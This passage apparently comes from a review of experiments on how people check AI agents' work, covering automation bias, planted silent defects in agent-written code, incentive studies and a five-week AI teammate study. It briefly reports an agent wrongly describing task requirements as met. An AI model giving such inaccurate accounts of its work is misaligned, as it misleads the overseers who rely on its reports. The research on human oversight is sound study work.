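In an X-ray screening task, a detector's output does not depend on the screener, so an experimenter can run a real detector on every image beforehand, record its output and find out where it fails. Participants then see just what the live detector would have shown them. An agent's output, however, depends on what the person asks for and how they answer its questions. A recording leaves out this exchange, which may be where a good supervisor prevents most errors.

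In the last of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 new participants each judged eight recorded answers, four right and four wrong. They imagined they had set the agent a task and come back to check the result. They could search the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer. Half the answers came with the standard display of the agent's steps and screenshots. The other half had the same display plus a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The researchers wrote these lists by hand, following the agent's own account, so they gave a green tick even to requirements the agent had wrongly reported as met.

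The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages that the researchers report.

| | Standard display | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

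The new display saved time but did not help people catch more errors. People using it were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, but this increase is uncertain because it is based on 11 judgements in each condition, some from the same people.

The researchers chose the agent's answers so that half were wrong. With the standard display, 11 of the 33 answers that participants accepted were wrong. If the agent had been wrong only 10% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, about 5% of accepted answers would have been wrong. But people who rarely see errors would probably check less and might miss a larger share of them, as screeners do with weapons when weapons are rare.

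Asking people directly whether each answer was correct probably also made them more careful. In the live study, where nobody asked this, one participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Planted errors in computer code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves. They had 36 people who knew at least basic Python use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and had a visible defect that failed them in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

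One task was to calculate what a customer owed. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each program, so they could identify where participants' checking failed.

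| Step | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two further defects in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two steps, when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. These actions looked like supervision, so counting them would not have revealed the problem. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference must be the time the repair took.

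The 39% is specific to these defects and is not a general detection rate for coding agents. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, a difference that Dissanayake and colleagues had not seen in their pilot tests. Four of every six programs also started out wrong, and participants saw their results halfway through. One then suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but people looking for traps are not behaving as they would at work.

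A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

### Do these experiments count as microworlds?

The coding experiment is a microworld in the same loose sense as the X-ray task. It keeps the part of the job under study, deciding whether to accept someone else's work, and leaves out the large programs and long projects that surround it. It also comes closer than the X-ray task to Brehmer and Dörner's stricter criteria, because each change to the code affects what the participant faces next. Unlike a simulated fire or dairy, however, the situation does not change while the participant thinks.

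The live browser study is not a microworld, because nothing in it was simulated. The pizza restaurant was real, and its menu could have changed from one day to the next. The study with recorded answers is a hybrid, because it combined a fixed recording of the agent with the live web.

An experimenter could turn the aquarium task into a microworld by copying the website to a private server and fixing the prices. The agent would still make its own errors, but the experimenter would know the right answer and could repeat the task exactly. For half the participants, the experimenter could also show the residents' prices without a tick box. If the agent's error disappeared, that would confirm its cause. The experimenter could then test whether people who had learned the cause checked for it on an unfamiliar site.

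### Who takes part, and whether they have a reason to check

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, seven of which simulated the AI instead of using a real system. Participants in 20 of the experiments were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, but nearly half used tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise. Simulation is also common in research on teams of people and AI. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 29 of 54 studies as experimental or simulated set-ups and another 17 as commercial games.

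Raees and Papangelis object that people may not respond to a simulated system as they would to a real one. They also want different studies to use more uniform systems so that researchers can compare the results. These aims conflict because a scripted aid is much easier to copy exactly than a commercial model. Simulated aids are best used to isolate one feature of advice, provided that their errors are plausible. Recruiting people with no connection to the task is harder to defend than using a simulated aid when a study is about how carefully professionals check advice.

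The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias (following a system's advice in place of one's own judgement) and four that did not. Its breakdown of those nine studies adds up to ten, so the counts below are approximate.

| Participants and task | Studies | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, on a task in which they had no stake | 5 | Found |
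| People trained in the field, on a task unlike their work | 2 | Found |
| People trained in the field, on their own kind of task | 3 | Found, but much weaker |
| People trained in the field, on their own kind of task | 4 | Not found |

The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. The table is consistent with that, but also with other explanations. Experts know more, so they can recognise bad advice even if they have no more reason to look for it. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which nobody can settle by studying the data more closely. Counting studies for and against ignores their size, and a small study of experts could easily miss a moderate bias.

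The two studies of trained people on unfamiliar tasks are the most informative because they show that training alone does not prevent the bias. In one, participants including medical students labelled articles by topic. But they had no stake in the labels and no practice at labelling, so even these studies cannot separate the effects of motivation from those of skill.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested incentives in *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 crowd workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models. They offered a random half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

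This is only weak evidence against the incentive explanation, because the average worker could expect to gain 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 payment. As with Drzakowski's prize, most people would win nothing however hard they tried.

Extra work did change how the workers behaved, although a remote chance of a bonus did not. In another part of the experiment, half of them had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake. Accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra typing and 66% without it). In terms of signal detection theory, the extra work mainly shifted their criterion for rejecting a figure.

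Knowledge mattered more than either. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Incentives probably partly explain why crowd workers show more automation bias, but these results suggest that lack of knowledge is at least as important. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the same cases to experts and crowd workers and paying a random half of each group a worthwhile sum for every error they caught.

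The rate of planted errors can also favour some participants over others. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate in the emissions task, and Beck and colleagues regard attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a worker who readily rejected figures would do well. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the same worker would mostly reject correct ones.

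An experiment with a real model and motivated participants can still mislead if the task is artificial. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of testing an AI that judged the fat content of meals. In the proxy task, people saw the AI's explanation and predicted what it would decide. In the other task, they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed. The X-ray task avoids the problem with proxy tasks because participants decide whether to search the bag instead of guessing what the detector will show.

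### Five weeks with an AI teammate

A single-session experiment can miss changes that take weeks. For *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 48 students in 17 teams work every week with an agent called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each chat lasted about ten minutes, and the software controlled when the agent joined in. The agent challenged quick agreement in nine teams, and in the other eight it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged ideas that others had ignored.

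Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session. But the teams with the supportive agent started below the others and finished above them on questions about how well team members built on each other's ideas and handled disagreement. On this measure, testing only the first week would have favored the challenging agent, while testing only the last week would have favored the supportive one.

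Students' trust in AI before the study did not predict how helpful they found the agent. Their ratings rose and fell with how much it contributed each week. Drzakowski's students likewise seem to have judged the weapon detector by their experience with it.

The study also shows how hard it is to keep a live system constant for five weeks. The researchers revised both versions of the agent after the first session and excluded the third session because of a technical fault. They argue that the comparison is still fair because both versions changed in the same way at the same time. Their argument works well for the difference in helpfulness, which appeared in every session, but is weaker for the reversal. The reversal depends on the supportive teams' low start in week one, and the same revision could have improved one version more than the other.

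Nixon and colleagues also found that the teams that rated the agent least helpful improved most (a correlation of 0.64), so some students may have bonded over their irritation with it. The agent's work contained no planted errors, so the study cannot show whether people check less after weeks of reliable help. A researcher could test this by adding one silent defect a week to a longer version of the coding experiment.

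### Platforms for live experiments

The five-week study ran on TRAIL, a platform that lets researchers set an agent's personality and when it speaks. TRAIL limits the agent to about 30% of the messages so that it does not crowd out the people.

Ju and Aral (2026) describe a more general system in *Pairit*. The researcher writes one file that sets the pages participants see, how the program assigns them to groups, the agent's model and instructions, and when the agent may act. The platform records every message and every change to a shared document. Ju and Aral have used it with 2,234 people who worked in pairs on advertisements and 2,500 who negotiated with AI assistance. They argue that older platforms such as oTree and Empirica, which coordinate live sessions between people, do not let researchers use one file to define an agent that both talks and edits shared work. They co-founded the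 company that makes Pairit, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Another laboratory can inspect such a file and run the same procedure. But the file only names the model, so if the provider changes or withdraws that model, the file will no longer reproduce the original experiment. The logs will stay useful for longer because they record what the agent did and what each participant saw. Even after the model is gone, another team could search them for the agent's errors and show those errors to new participants as recorded output.
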